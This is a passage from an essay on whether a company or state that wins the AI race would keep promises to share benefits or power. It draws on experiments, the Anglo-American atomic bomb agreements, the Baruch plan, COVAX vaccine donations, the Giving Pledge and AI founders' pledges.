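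The leaders had also promised nothing. They had said what a responsible leader should do, which is closer to an AI company's statement of principles than to a pledge. Such statements may have little effect even without a change in power. *Mis-Nudging Morality* found that asking people to state a fair wage before they had the chance to overpay themselves did not prevent self-serving choices. Vanberg's students, by contrast, were much more likely to share with someone they had made a promise to. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest asking a prospective winner's leaders for specific promises to specific people.

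Some well-known findings about the psychology of power have failed to replicate. In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that holding an expansive pose for a few minutes raised people's testosterone and made them take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with a much larger sample, people said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and willingness to take risks did not change. This does not refute Bendahan and colleagues' finding that power corrupted leaders with high testosterone the most, because they measured natural testosterone levels and did not try to alter them. But that finding comes from one sample of students, so it is a weak basis for choosing leaders. Their main result is more reliable because they gave people real control over money, whereas many earlier researchers only asked people to imagine or remember being powerful.

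### When control reduces good will

The founder in the earlier example stopped feeling guilty about breaking a promise once a fine put a price on doing so. In 2006, the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published an experiment on a similar effect. One student decided how much money to give up, and another student received twice that amount. Before that decision, the recipient could either impose a small minimum or leave the giver free to choose.

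Most givers gave less when the recipient imposed a minimum, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. Imposing a low minimum left recipients worse off on average than imposing none, while the highest minimum roughly made up for the lost good will. This fits the suggestion that weak penalties are the most dangerous.

The effect now looks smaller than it first did. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner later repeated the experiment with four groups of students and mostly found modest losses of good will, usually too small to make control backfire. So the fact that binding rules for AI companies might offend honest leaders is not enough reason to reject them.

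Givers in these experiments also could not give less than the minimum. A winner with a decisive advantage might ignore any rule its partners had imposed. The partners would then have lost some of its good will without gaining any protection. This is another reason to let leaders propose the rules themselves, although the experiments did not test whether people resent rules they proposed themselves.

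### Whether people believe a powerful state

Experiments on states mostly test whether an audience believes a promise, because researchers can't randomly make some countries stronger and see which of them keep their word. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a state making demands needs other countries to believe both that it will punish them if they refuse and that it will leave them alone if they comply. A country that expects to be punished either way has no reason to give in.

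As a state becomes more powerful, its threats become more believable and its assurances less so. Cebul and colleagues conclude that powerful states need a reputation for restraint. They support this with a survey experiment in which a nationally representative sample of Americans responded to a hypothetical dispute with China.

Patell and Guest describe two ways such a reputation could help a prospective winner of the AI race. Rivals may be inclined to trust a state with a good record, or they may think the state values its reputation too much to give it up, but a decisive advantage would weaken both reasons for trust.

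Takei's survey experiment also supports the idea that concern for reputation makes assurances believable. But people's reactions to an imagined scenario are weak evidence of what voters would do after a real victory, and surveys can't show what would happen if a winner's leaders no longer needed to win elections.

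## Historical cases of promises made before victory

A few countries have made promises to partners and then come out of a contest far stronger than them. The closest parallel to the AI race is the atomic bomb. Britain helped the United States build it and received promises of cooperation in return, but a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States made most of that cooperation a crime.

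### Britain and the American bomb

In the summer of 1941, Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that British scientists had worked out how to make a uranium bomb, and that their government was unenthusiastic when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell warned that whoever owned the necessary plant could dictate terms to everyone else. However much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself "completely at his mercy". But wartime Britain could not spare the steel or the skilled workers even for a pilot plant. Within a year the American project had overtaken Britain's, and the British minister in charge was calling his country's early research "a dwindling asset".

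In June 1942 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to share information without restriction, but according to the International Churchill Society (2013) they did not put this in writing. By early 1943 Churchill was asking Washington to resume cooperation. The two leaders then signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943. Its terms, as printed in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), were that the two countries would:

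- never use the bomb against each other
- not use it against anyone else without each other's consent
- not pass information about it to others without each other's consent
- let the American president decide what share Britain would get of any industrial benefits after the war
- exchange information through a joint committee in Washington.

The exchange had to be "full and effective" in scientific research. For the design and operation of large plants, it depended on whatever arrangements the committee thought would help finish the bomb quickly.

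In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, a short note that extended full atomic collaboration between the United States and Britain, for military and commercial purposes, beyond the defeat of Japan "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". As written, neither country could end the arrangement alone.

Secretary of War Stimson and Roosevelt's two chief science advisers sat on the Quebec committee, so part of the American government knew about that agreement, but Congress did not. According to Brown, Roosevelt told nobody in his government about the Hyde Park note before he died in April 1945. His officials had no authenticated copy, so Stimson asked the British, who wanted the promise kept, for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the note in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

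In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a further memorandum, which called for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". Britain then asked for help building plants to produce plutonium. Truman's *Control of Atomic Weapons* reprints his reply to Prime Minister Attlee, which called the phrase "very general". Truman wrote that nobody had told him it covered help with building plants, and that he would not have signed if they had. Attlee answered that Britain had assisted the American project believing it would be free to use what was learned there. He also asked Canada's Mackenzie King to support his reading of the memorandum. Acheson (1946) reported in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* that King had declined and had sent a letter that avoided interpreting the 1945 memorandum.

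Congress settled the matter with the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. Passing on restricted information, civilian or military, could now carry the death penalty. The original bill had allowed some international exchange, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was considering it. Brown notes that a section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information".

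In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own atomic bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told them that Britain should not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". Brown concludes that distrust of the United States was one of Britain's reasons, along with fear of the Soviet Union and the wish to remain a great power.

Britain still had its veto over the use of the bomb and was receiving half of the new uranium ore. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records a meeting in November 1947 at which the State Department's Robert Lovett said he wanted to scrap the veto and obtain most of Britain's uranium. Senator Vandenberg warned that if this failed, he would have to propose conditions on American aid to Britain. In January 1948 the two countries and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with a new arrangement.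 According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, the United States got most of the available ore from then on, and Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, which the Americans applied more narrowly than Britain wanted.

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. Five years later the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellites, and American defence officials suddenly felt vulnerable. President Eisenhower, who already thought the McMahon Act unfair to America's allies, agreed with Prime Minister Macmillan to resume nuclear cooperation. Their 1958 agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), allowed the two countries to exchange information on weapon design. According to its preamble, both had already made "substantial progress" in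 developing atomic weapons. The agreement, as amended, is still in force.

### Calculation, new people or loose wording

Churchill blamed the McMahon Act on Congress's ignorance of the Quebec Agreement. According to Hansard (1954), the official record of the British Parliament, he told the Commons that he had shown the agreement to Senator McMahon in 1952, and that McMahon had replied at once that there would have been no McMahon Act if his committee had seen it. In public, McMahon said only that nobody had disclosed the agreements to his committee and that Congress might now reconsider the matter. Attlee said in the same debate that he had had no reason to suspect that the American government was withholding this information from its own legislators.

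Ignorance probably helps explain the Act, but it cannot explain the twelve years that followed. By November 1947, Vandenberg and another leading senator had known about the Quebec Agreement for some time and wanted to be rid of the British veto. In July 1949, Congress's atomic energy committee discussed new talks with Britain. According to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949), Senator Millikin thought that the United States "held all the aces" and should play them, while Senator Hickenlooper found any proposal to give away American secrets "offensive".

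Loose wording gave the Americans a respectable argument. Truman was right that the Quebec Agreement did not promise Britain the designs of plants after the war. The Hyde Park note is harder to dismiss, though even "full collaboration" does not specify who must hand over what. But clearer wording might have prevented the November 1945 agreement, since Truman said he would have refused to sign such terms. The 1958 agreement has lasted although its terms are weaker than those of Hyde Park. Each country decides for itself whether an exchange would be too risky, and either can end the exchange of information at the close of a fixed term by giving a year's notice.

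American cooperation seems to have followed self-interest. Attlee complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate on uranium, which benefited them, but reluctant to share information that would benefit Britain. Full exchange resumed only when Britain had weapons and expertise of its own to contribute. Real fears about security also played a part, especially after the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb and then for the British programme, confessed in 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union. Most likely, secrecy and Roosevelt's death made the promise easy to break, and the United States then saw little to gain from restoring it until Britain was useful again.

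Secret promises are especially easy to break. Legislators who don't know about one can break it by accident, and a government loses little reputation by breaking a promise the public never heard of. A private assurance from the head of an AI company to a partner would have the same weaknesses.

### An offer to give up the bomb

While Congress was debating the McMahon Act, the United States also offered to give up its monopoly altogether. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as a diplomat, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. It had a fixed order:

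1. States would sign a treaty with punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.
2. An international authority would survey the world's uranium and take control of mines and of plants that could produce material for bombs.
3. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its remaining knowledge.

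The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its mines and laboratories and abandon its own bomb project while the United States was still armed. If the Americans then declared the controls inadequate and kept their bombs, nobody could have punished them. The Soviets could not have made their sites secret again, whereas American scientists would still have known how to build bombs even if the United States had given up the ones it had. Splitting an exchange into stages helps only if each side gives up something comparable at each stage, and the United States would have made its largest concession last.

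The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, so the Americans would have disarmed first and then relied on a Soviet promise to accept inspectors. According to a US government paper put online by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, it would have banned atomic weapons, required all stocks to be destroyed within three months of ratification, and kept the veto for any system of control. In December 1946 a UN commission approved the main principles of the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but the plan went no further. Even some of its supporters had doubts about inspection. Attlee had told other Commonwealth leaders in May that he was sceptical of an international inspectorate, according to *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* (1946), published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT).

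Historians disagree about how sincere the two sides were. Barton Bernstein argued in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither was prepared to take the risks the other required. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives reason to doubt that any American offer would have stopped Stalin, who had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that the plan had broad support in the United States but that some of it was "tenuous and cynical". Several of the scientists and officials who drafted the original proposal plainly meant it, while other supporters could safely back an offer they expected the Soviets to refuse. To judge American sincerity, a rival would have had to guess which group would be in charge several years later, when the time came to scrap the bombs.

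### A king who could be removed

Some rulers have managed to bind themselves to their promises. English kings in the seventeenth century were bad debtors, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments to the bankers who had lent to him. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 solved this problem. Parliament, which had just replaced James II with William and Mary, now controlled taxation, and kings lost the power to dismiss judges at will. A king who defaulted would have faced a Parliament that included many lenders and their allies and had removed two kings in forty years.

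The Crown gained from this loss of power because people became willing to lend to it. The government borrowed mostly to pay for war with France, and its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. It paid up to 14% interest in the early 1690s but about 3% by the 1730s.

Critics have attacked both the evidence and the explanation. Gregory Clark (1996) found no break around 1688 in the returns on land and other private investments, which suggests that property was already fairly safe. Sussman and Yafeh (2006) showed that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the reforms, and rose and fell with wars. David Stasavage (2003) argued that the constitution alone was not enough. Lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs were in power, because that party included many of the government's creditors. If he is right, the promise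 held because the creditors it protected helped govern.

The same government treated people without that protection very differently. In 1691 the last Irish Catholic army loyal to James II surrendered at Limerick, after William's commanders promised that Catholics would keep the religious freedoms they had had under Charles II. Most of the soldiers then left for France. The Irish Parliament had already begun to pass laws against Catholics by 1697, when it ratified only a weakened version of the treaty. Catholics had given up their army in return for the promise, and they had no members in Parliament to defend it.

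### The vote as a lasting promise

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century European elites gave the vote to poorer citizens, who would use it to tax them, because a promise to pay them money instead would not have been credible. The poor could threaten a revolution only occasionally, such as during an economic crisis, and the elite would have no reason to keep paying once the danger had passed.

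For example, suppose the poor value a revolution at 40, and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The elite will share 10 in any year when a revolution is possible and nothing in other years. If the poor expect to be able to revolt in half of all future years, the sharing is worth 10 + 45 = 55 to them, so they don't revolt. If they expect to be able to revolt in only one year in ten, it is worth 10 + 9 = 19, so they revolt now. The elite can prevent this by giving the poor the vote, which is worth 100 to them if it secures them 10 every year.

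People who can rarely threaten the elite need lasting power the most, and they are also the most likely to get it if they press for it while they can. Partners of a prospective AI winner are in this position if they expect to lose their leverage soon, so they should prefer a permanent say in decisions to a generous payment.

Some evidence supports this account. Earl Grey, who led Britain's first major extension of the vote in 1832, said he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, studied the local assemblies that Russia created in 1864 and found that peasants received fewer seats in districts where unrest had been more frequent, as the model predicts. However, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue that Britain's reforms did not need a threat of revolution, because much of the elite wanted a wider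 electorate that would push politicians to spend more on public services such as sanitation and less on favours for a few.

Elites have also taken the vote back. After federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the American South in 1877, the southern states gradually disenfranchised nearly all of them, although the constitutional amendment guaranteeing their right to vote remained in force.

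### Settlements after civil wars

Peace agreements in civil wars usually require soldiers to hand in their weapons, often to an army that their enemies control. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) argues that this is why such wars are hard to end by negotiation, even when both sides can agree on terms. Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, compared with 20% of civil wars. Negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the settlement, and usually failed otherwise.

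Page Fortna (2008) found that peacekeepers tend to go to the more difficult cases and that peace still lasts longer where they go, which is evidence against the objection that outsiders guarantee only the settlements that would have lasted anyway. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) studied 38 negotiated settlements and found that peace was also more durable when the former enemies shared power in several ways at once, such as through cabinet posts, regional self-government and places in the army. Monica Toft (2010) found that wars ending in negotiated settlements were more likely to restart than wars that one side won outright.

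Guarantors can break their promises too. The United Nations sent about 2,500 soldiers to Rwanda to support a peace agreement signed in 1993. When mass killings began there in April 1994, the Security Council voted to withdraw all but 270 of them. After an AI race, the only guarantor strong enough to hold the winner to its promises might be a joint enforcer that the rivals had built beforehand.

### Beneficiaries with power of their own

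In the cases where promises held, the people who benefited could act against a breach. England's creditors had allies in Parliament, and new voters could vote governments out. Former rebels had foreign troops nearby or posts in the new army. The United States refused Britain full atomic cooperation when Britain had only written agreements and a history of shared work, but granted it after Britain had built its own bombs. The Irish Catholics at Limerick and Black voters in the American South had written guarantees but could not enforce them.

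These cases are few and uneven, however. Only one country has ever had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and the other cases differ from the AI race in many ways. It is also hard to separate cause from effect, because strong beneficiaries may get both better promises and better compliance.

Historians are also more likely to write about dramatic betrayals than about promises quietly kept, so a list of famous failures exaggerates how often the strong break their word. In 1934 the United States promised the Philippines independence after a transition of about ten years. It kept that promise on 4 July 1946, less than a month before Truman signed the McMahon Act, although the Filipinos could not have forced it to. The United States did not act purely out of conscience, since American farmers had wanted independence because it would put tariffs on Philippine sugar, and the United States kept military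 bases there.

All of these winners could still be punished for breaking their promises. In mid-1946 the United States had only about nine atomic bombs, faced a large Soviet army in Europe and needed uranium from the Belgian Congo. An AI company or state with a decisive advantage would have less to lose by reneging than the United States did. It might also have less reason to renege, because much of the American reluctance to share atomic secrets came from fear of the Soviet Union, and a winner without rivals would have no such fear.

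## Whether abundance makes promises cheap to keep

In the earlier example, a winning company would lose 50 by sharing its gains, and that was reason enough to renege. But if AI made the company a thousand times richer, it might hardly notice the loss. Some optimists therefore worry little about enforcement, because they expect a winner to have so much that even slight goodwill would make it share.

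### The argument from plenty

*Open Thread 415*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how much of the world's wealth people without savings that grow with the economy would need from others to stay as well off as they are now. They would need 1% after 100-fold growth, and 0.0001% after millionfold growth, which would mean using the resources of the solar system. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, and many people who are getting rich from AI have shown an interest in giving.

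Another post on the same blog, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, goes further. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so the post concludes that even if a few oligarchs captured everything, the worst that could happen to anyone else would be "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies".

For this to work, the winner only has to care a little about other people and have little use for what it gives away. It doesn't have to fear anyone or be especially honest. *On Owning Galaxies* objects that property rights may not survive such powerful AI. Without them, a winner could still give away whatever it controlled, but people could keep their moons only as long as the winner let them.

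### The cost of giving away half

How much a winner would mind giving wealth away depends on what it wants. Suppose it has 1 unit of wealth before winning and 1,000 afterwards, and has promised to give away half. Its utility might be logarithmic (again in base 10) or linear, as in the earlier example of the United States and China. It might also be satiable, meaning that extra wealth eventually stops mattering. A simple example is *w*/(*w* + 1), where *w* is wealth, which rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1.

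| Utility | Loss from giving away half of 1 unit | Loss from giving away half of 1,000 units | Loss after victory, as a share of what the winner gained by winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.30 | 0.30 | 10% |
| Satiable | 0.17 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Linear | 0.5 | 500 | 50% |

A satiable winner loses almost nothing by keeping its promise. Abundance helps less if utility is logarithmic, the assumption that made early deals so attractive to risk-averse states. As such a winner grows richer, giving away a fixed amount lowers its utility by less, but giving away half its wealth always lowers it by 0.30. The Windfall Clause and the pledges of AI founders both promise shares.

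Now suppose the winner's good will is slight, so that it would sacrifice at most a hundredth of the utility it gained by winning. The satiable winner would give away up to 83% of its wealth, so it would keep its promise to give half. The logarithmic winner would give at most about 7% and the linear winner 1%, so both would break it. But 1% is still 10 units, ten times what the winner owned before its victory. Slight good will might therefore be enough to make a great many people rich by today's standards, even if the winner broke its promise.

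A winner with no good will would keep everything in all three cases, because nobody could punish it and even 0.001 is more than nothing. Abundance would weaken even a penalty set as a share of a satiable winner's wealth, because confiscating half would hurt the winner no more than giving that half away.

### Aims that grow with wealth

People who want wealth for comfort probably gain little from more of it past some point, since one person can only live in so many houses. Moral and ideological aims are harder to satisfy. If a winner wants to fill space with happy lives, the second galaxy can hold as many as the first, and giving away half the galaxies could mean half as many happy lives. Forethought notes that people with impartial values may value resources more linearly. An idealist could therefore lose more by sharing, by their own standards, than someone who wants comfort, and might even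 feel a duty to break the promise. Similarly, in Mohseni's model of AI systems, moderate care for humans could be enough only if the AI's own goals were easy to satisfy.

Even self-interest may be hard to satisfy over very long periods. If people can live as long as their energy lasts, someone with a hundredth as much energy can live only a hundredth as long.

Rivalry also means that a winner sacrifices a lot by keeping a promise to share, even when resources are abundant. Suppose each side's chance of winning a future conflict equals its share of all resources. A winner with 99.9% of them is almost certain to prevail, but if it gives its rivals half of what it has, its chance falls to about 50%. The drop is the same whether there are a thousand units to divide or a billion.

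### Sharing goods and sharing decisions

A promise of shared deliberation requires the winner to accept being outvoted, which is very different from giving away wealth. However rich the world becomes, only one party can rank first or have the final say, and the final say becomes more valuable as there is more to decide. Suppose a winner values its preferred use of 1,000 galaxies at 1,000 and the alternative at nothing. If it agrees to a vote that it has an even chance of losing, it gives up 500 on average. With a million galaxies, it would give up 500,000. Giving up the final say also makes the winner less secure, because the others could later vote to tax it heavily or put its leaders on trial.

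It is quite possible to give away a fortune and keep control. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy. But Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that under the company's plans for its stock market listing, the founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share. A founder would have a say in how that share votes as long as they kept 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing, so they could give away the other 98% and still help control the vote. (A separate trust would be able to appoint most of the board.)

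*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 post, criticises a scenario in which people can sell their claims to galaxies. The wealthy buy up the claims and end up in control, leaving a permanent underclass that is rich by 2026 standards. The scenario presents this as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful future. The post disagrees and points out that society could ban the sale of claims. That would prevent a repeat of what happened to Russia's vouchers, but a winner could then never buy out its co-owners.

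### What a small share or a veto would cost

Defenders of the argument from plenty can reply that people could ask for much less than half. A guaranteed 1% share would lower a winner's logarithmic utility by only 0.004, and even a winner with linear utility would lose 1% of its wealth. If most people want comfortable lives and the winner wants distant galaxies, both can have nearly everything they want.

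The argument that abundance makes promises easy to keep works fairly well for promises to share benefits, if people will settle for a small share. It also works for promises to spare rivals, because the territory they already hold would be a tiny part of what AI made available. But sparing them could be dangerous if they might use that territory to build powerful AI of their own. The argument is weak for a promise to step aside, because a company that steps aside gives up the victory itself and has to rely on someone else's good will.

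The share also has to be irrevocable. If the winner's goodwill has a 1% chance of ending each year, it has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

How much a winner loses by granting a veto depends on what the holder can block. Most winners would lose little if other countries could veto attacks on their own territory, or if people could veto a few terrible acts such as torture. A winner would lose much more by granting a veto over every use of space, because the holder could block everything until the winner made concessions. If the winner's plans are worth 1,000 to it and the two sides split that equally, the winner loses 500. Narrow vetoes can therefore protect people from the winner, but they give people little influence over the large questions of value. For that, people would need a broad veto or real votes, and a winner with strong views would lose a lot by granting either.

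### Vaccines after rich countries had enough

Covid vaccines were a good test of the argument from plenty because each person wants only a few doses, and the vaccines keep for only three to six months (Shao, 2024, *Hoarding Vaccines or Hedging Vaccine R&D Risks?*). Several rich countries still ordered far more than their populations needed. Critics accused them of hoarding, but Shao argues that they were hedging against the high risk that some vaccines would fail. Rich countries then promised to donate doses to poorer ones, mostly through COVAX, an international programme for buying and sharing vaccines.

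COVAX wanted donations to start in early 2021, when vaccines were scarcest. But large deliveries began only in the second half of the year, after donors had largely met their own demand for two doses per adult, according to *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2022). More than half of that year's donations arrived in the last six weeks of the year. By the end of December, Belgium, Denmark and Sweden had delivered what they had promised, but the United States had delivered only 43%, France 37% and Britain 22%.

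Think Global Health's *Billions Committed, Millions Delivered* found that by 29 November 2021 all donor countries, including China, had together delivered 567 million of the 2.74 billion Covid-19 vaccine doses they had promised, or 21%. Oxfam's *Latest data suggests rich countries are likely to have already secured majority* found that by mid-2022 the G7 countries and their European partners had delivered 49% of the 2.1 billion doses they had promised.

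The United States promised at least 1.1 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses before 2023, according to KFF's *U.S. International COVID-19 Vaccine Donations Tracker*. It had delivered about 272 million by late November 2021 and 551 million by mid-2022. By May 2023, after the deadline, it had delivered just over 687 million, or 62% of the promise (USAID, 2023), though no other country donated as much.

Problems in the recipient countries also contributed to the shortfall. Reuters reported in *Covid vaccine supply for global programme outstrips demand for first time* (2022) that in February 2022 COVAX was struggling to find takers for more than 300 million doses, because poorer countries lacked cold storage and money for distribution and some of their people were hesitant to be vaccinated. The Hill's *US, Pfizer to lower global vaccine donations due to 'reduced demand'* reports that the American government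 and Pfizer later cut deliveries, citing "reduced demand". But the donors had made distribution harder by sending doses late and with little notice. The head of the World Health Organization said two thirds of donated doses had less than three months left before they expired.

Donors did give much more once they had plenty, as the argument predicts, but by then the doses were less useful. Donors also took longer than expected to feel they had enough, because they started giving their own citizens third doses. The World Health Organization had asked them to delay third doses until every country had vaccinated 40% of its people. According to de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, only 8.5% of people in low-income countries had received a first dose by the end of 2021.

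COVAX also asked countries to donate doses without conditions, so that independent experts could approve a fair allocation. Many donors instead reserved doses for particular countries or bypassed COVAX. Portugal favoured its former colonies, and China and India sent many of their doses to neighbours. These countries wanted to choose who received even the vaccines they no longer needed, which is a discouraging sign for shared deliberation.

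### The Giving Pledge

Unlike vaccines, fortunes don't expire, and their owners can always find another use for them. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Its signatories, most of them billionaires, promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills, but the promise is not legally binding.

Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the pledge's results in *The Giving Pledge at 15* for the Institute for Policy Studies, an American research group that campaigns against inequality. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires. They had given away an average of 17.8% of their wealth, counting past gifts as part of it. Only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given more than half. Another seven signatories were no longer billionaires, largely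 because of their gifts. Of the 22 American signatories from any year who had died, eight had given at least half.

Meanwhile, the combined wealth of the 32 had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. That is a little over 9% a year before inflation, even after their giving. They would have had to give away roughly another 9% of it every year to stop it growing.

*Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz, 2025) reports the Giving Pledge organisation's reply that the review used incomplete data, left out gifts to foundations and gave a "misleading picture". The complaint about incomplete data is fair, and Collins and colleagues concede that donors can give through channels that disclose little. But they did count gifts to foundations in their estimates of each signatory's giving. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo,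 2026) reports that the organisation's interim head, Taryn Jensen, also says many signatories have already met their commitments. Buffett calls the pledge "quite a success".

Living signatories haven't broken their promise, since they can still keep it in their wills. Signatories who have died are a fairer test, though there are only 22 of them and lawyers were still settling some of their estates.

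About 80% of the estimated $206 billion that the Giving Pledge's original signatories gave went to private foundations, which they or their relatives usually control. Control also matters to some of the pledge's opponents. Signatories choose their own causes, but the investor Peter Thiel says he urged Elon Musk, a signatory who also founded the AI company xAI, to withdraw because "left-wing nonprofits" chosen by Gates would get the money. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, withdrew in 2024, and Larry Ellison of Oracle amended his pledge to allow giving to for-profit ventures, according to Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge*.

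Some people give generously without a pledge. George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge but has given away 76% of his wealth, according to a Forbes estimate cited in Fortune (2026).

### What AI founders have pledged

At the price of Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, the founders' 80% pledge was worth $112 billion. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They may be unable to sell most of their shares for up to a year, so it is too early to blame them for delay. But if the shares keep rising, the founders will face the same temptation to wait as the signatories of the Giving Pledge, whose promised gifts grew every year they delayed.

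Anthropic has gone further than a promise by putting 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by a further 50% of a set baseline, so the gift could grow with a windfall. However, Anthropic wholly owns the fund, the additions are optional, and the company has not announced when the fund will start paying out.

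OpenAI's charitable foundation is further along. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 but gave only about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is roughly 0.02% of its assets. Giving has since sped up, and in December the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026) reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

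### From billions to a far larger windfall

None of these donors had anything like a thousandfold windfall, and all of them still faced courts, tax authorities or voters. A winner with a decisive advantage would have more to give, but fewer people could embarrass or punish it for giving nothing. The billionaires are still informative because they already had more than they could spend on themselves. If they wanted only personal comfort, giving away half would have taken almost nothing from them, and most of the original signatories would probably have done it by now.

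Their record is much more encouraging for people who would be satisfied with a small share. An average of 17.8% is many times the 1% that *Open Thread 415* calls for after 100-fold growth. But these donors had volunteered to give, and only about 13% of American billionaires have signed the pledge. They also chose who benefited, and at least 24 of the 57 original signatories gave most of their donations to institutions they had founded, nearly all of them medical or educational. A winner could likewise give a sixth of its wealth to hospitals and universities it had founded and still leave billions of people without an income.

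## Vague and incomplete pledges by AI developers and governments

Signatories of the Giving Pledge can put off giving until they die, and many promises about AI are far less specific. An incomplete pledge leaves open when it applies, what it requires or who decides, so its maker may be able to avoid the sacrifice it implies without ever breaking it.

### Why some gaps are unavoidable

Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, modelled a buyer and a seller who sign a contract and then spend money preparing for the deal. Both learn only afterwards how much the buyer will value the goods and what they will cost the seller to make. These amounts depend on too many circumstances to list in advance. Neither side can prove them to a court, which can verify only whether the seller delivered and who paid what. The contract can therefore set one payment for delivery and another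 for no delivery, but it can't make the price depend on what the goods turn out to be worth.

The two sides can renegotiate once they know more. But each may then have to share the benefit of its earlier spending with the other, so it spends too little. For example, a chipmaker could spend 30 on a data centre that would make an AI company's product worth 50 more. If they leave the division open and the chipmaker expects an equal split later, it would get 25 and lose 5, so it doesn't build. It has even less reason to build if it expects the company to be strong enough by then to keep all 50.

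Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in every case the contract doesn't cover. AI companies usually own their models. If a company promises to share the benefits of a model without specifying how, it will probably decide how itself, after it has won the race.

### Six things a pledge can leave open

| Gap | Open question | How a winner could use it |
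|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What event makes the promise due? | Deny that the event has happened |
| Duty | What does the winner have to do, and how much of it? | Do the cheapest thing that fits the words |
| Judge | Who decides whether the trigger has occurred and the winner has done enough? | Decide in its own favour |
| Deadline | By when? | Wait |
| Beneficiary | Who can claim the benefit, and who can complain? | Choose friendly recipients |
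| Power to amend | Who can change or cancel the promise? | Rewrite it after victory |

The most important parts of a pledge are who judges compliance and who can amend the terms, because whoever holds these powers can reinterpret or change everything else. For example, a precise trigger offers little protection if the winner can replace it the day before it applies.

Gaps also weaken penalties. In the earlier example, a penalty of 60 was enough to make a winning company share its gains, which would lose it 50. Suppose the pledge is so vague that people have only a 70% chance of agreeing that the company broke it. The expected penalty falls to 42, less than the company would lose by sharing, so it keeps everything. Vague terms can also lead people to punish a company that kept its word. If the chance of that is 20%, the company's expected loss from keeping the promise is 62 (50 from sharing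 and 12 from the penalty), compared with 42 from breaking it.

### Honest flexibility and exits

Some pledges are vague because the people making them don't yet know how to carry them out. In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but added, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". This was a fair admission, since no such mechanism had ever existed, and it was more informative than an invented procedure would have been.

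In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI promises to distribute the benefits of AI "as widely as possible". But the company decides what is possible, and it could always say that sharing more would slow its research or endanger its finances. If OpenAI won the AI race, it could therefore share very little and still claim to have kept this promise.

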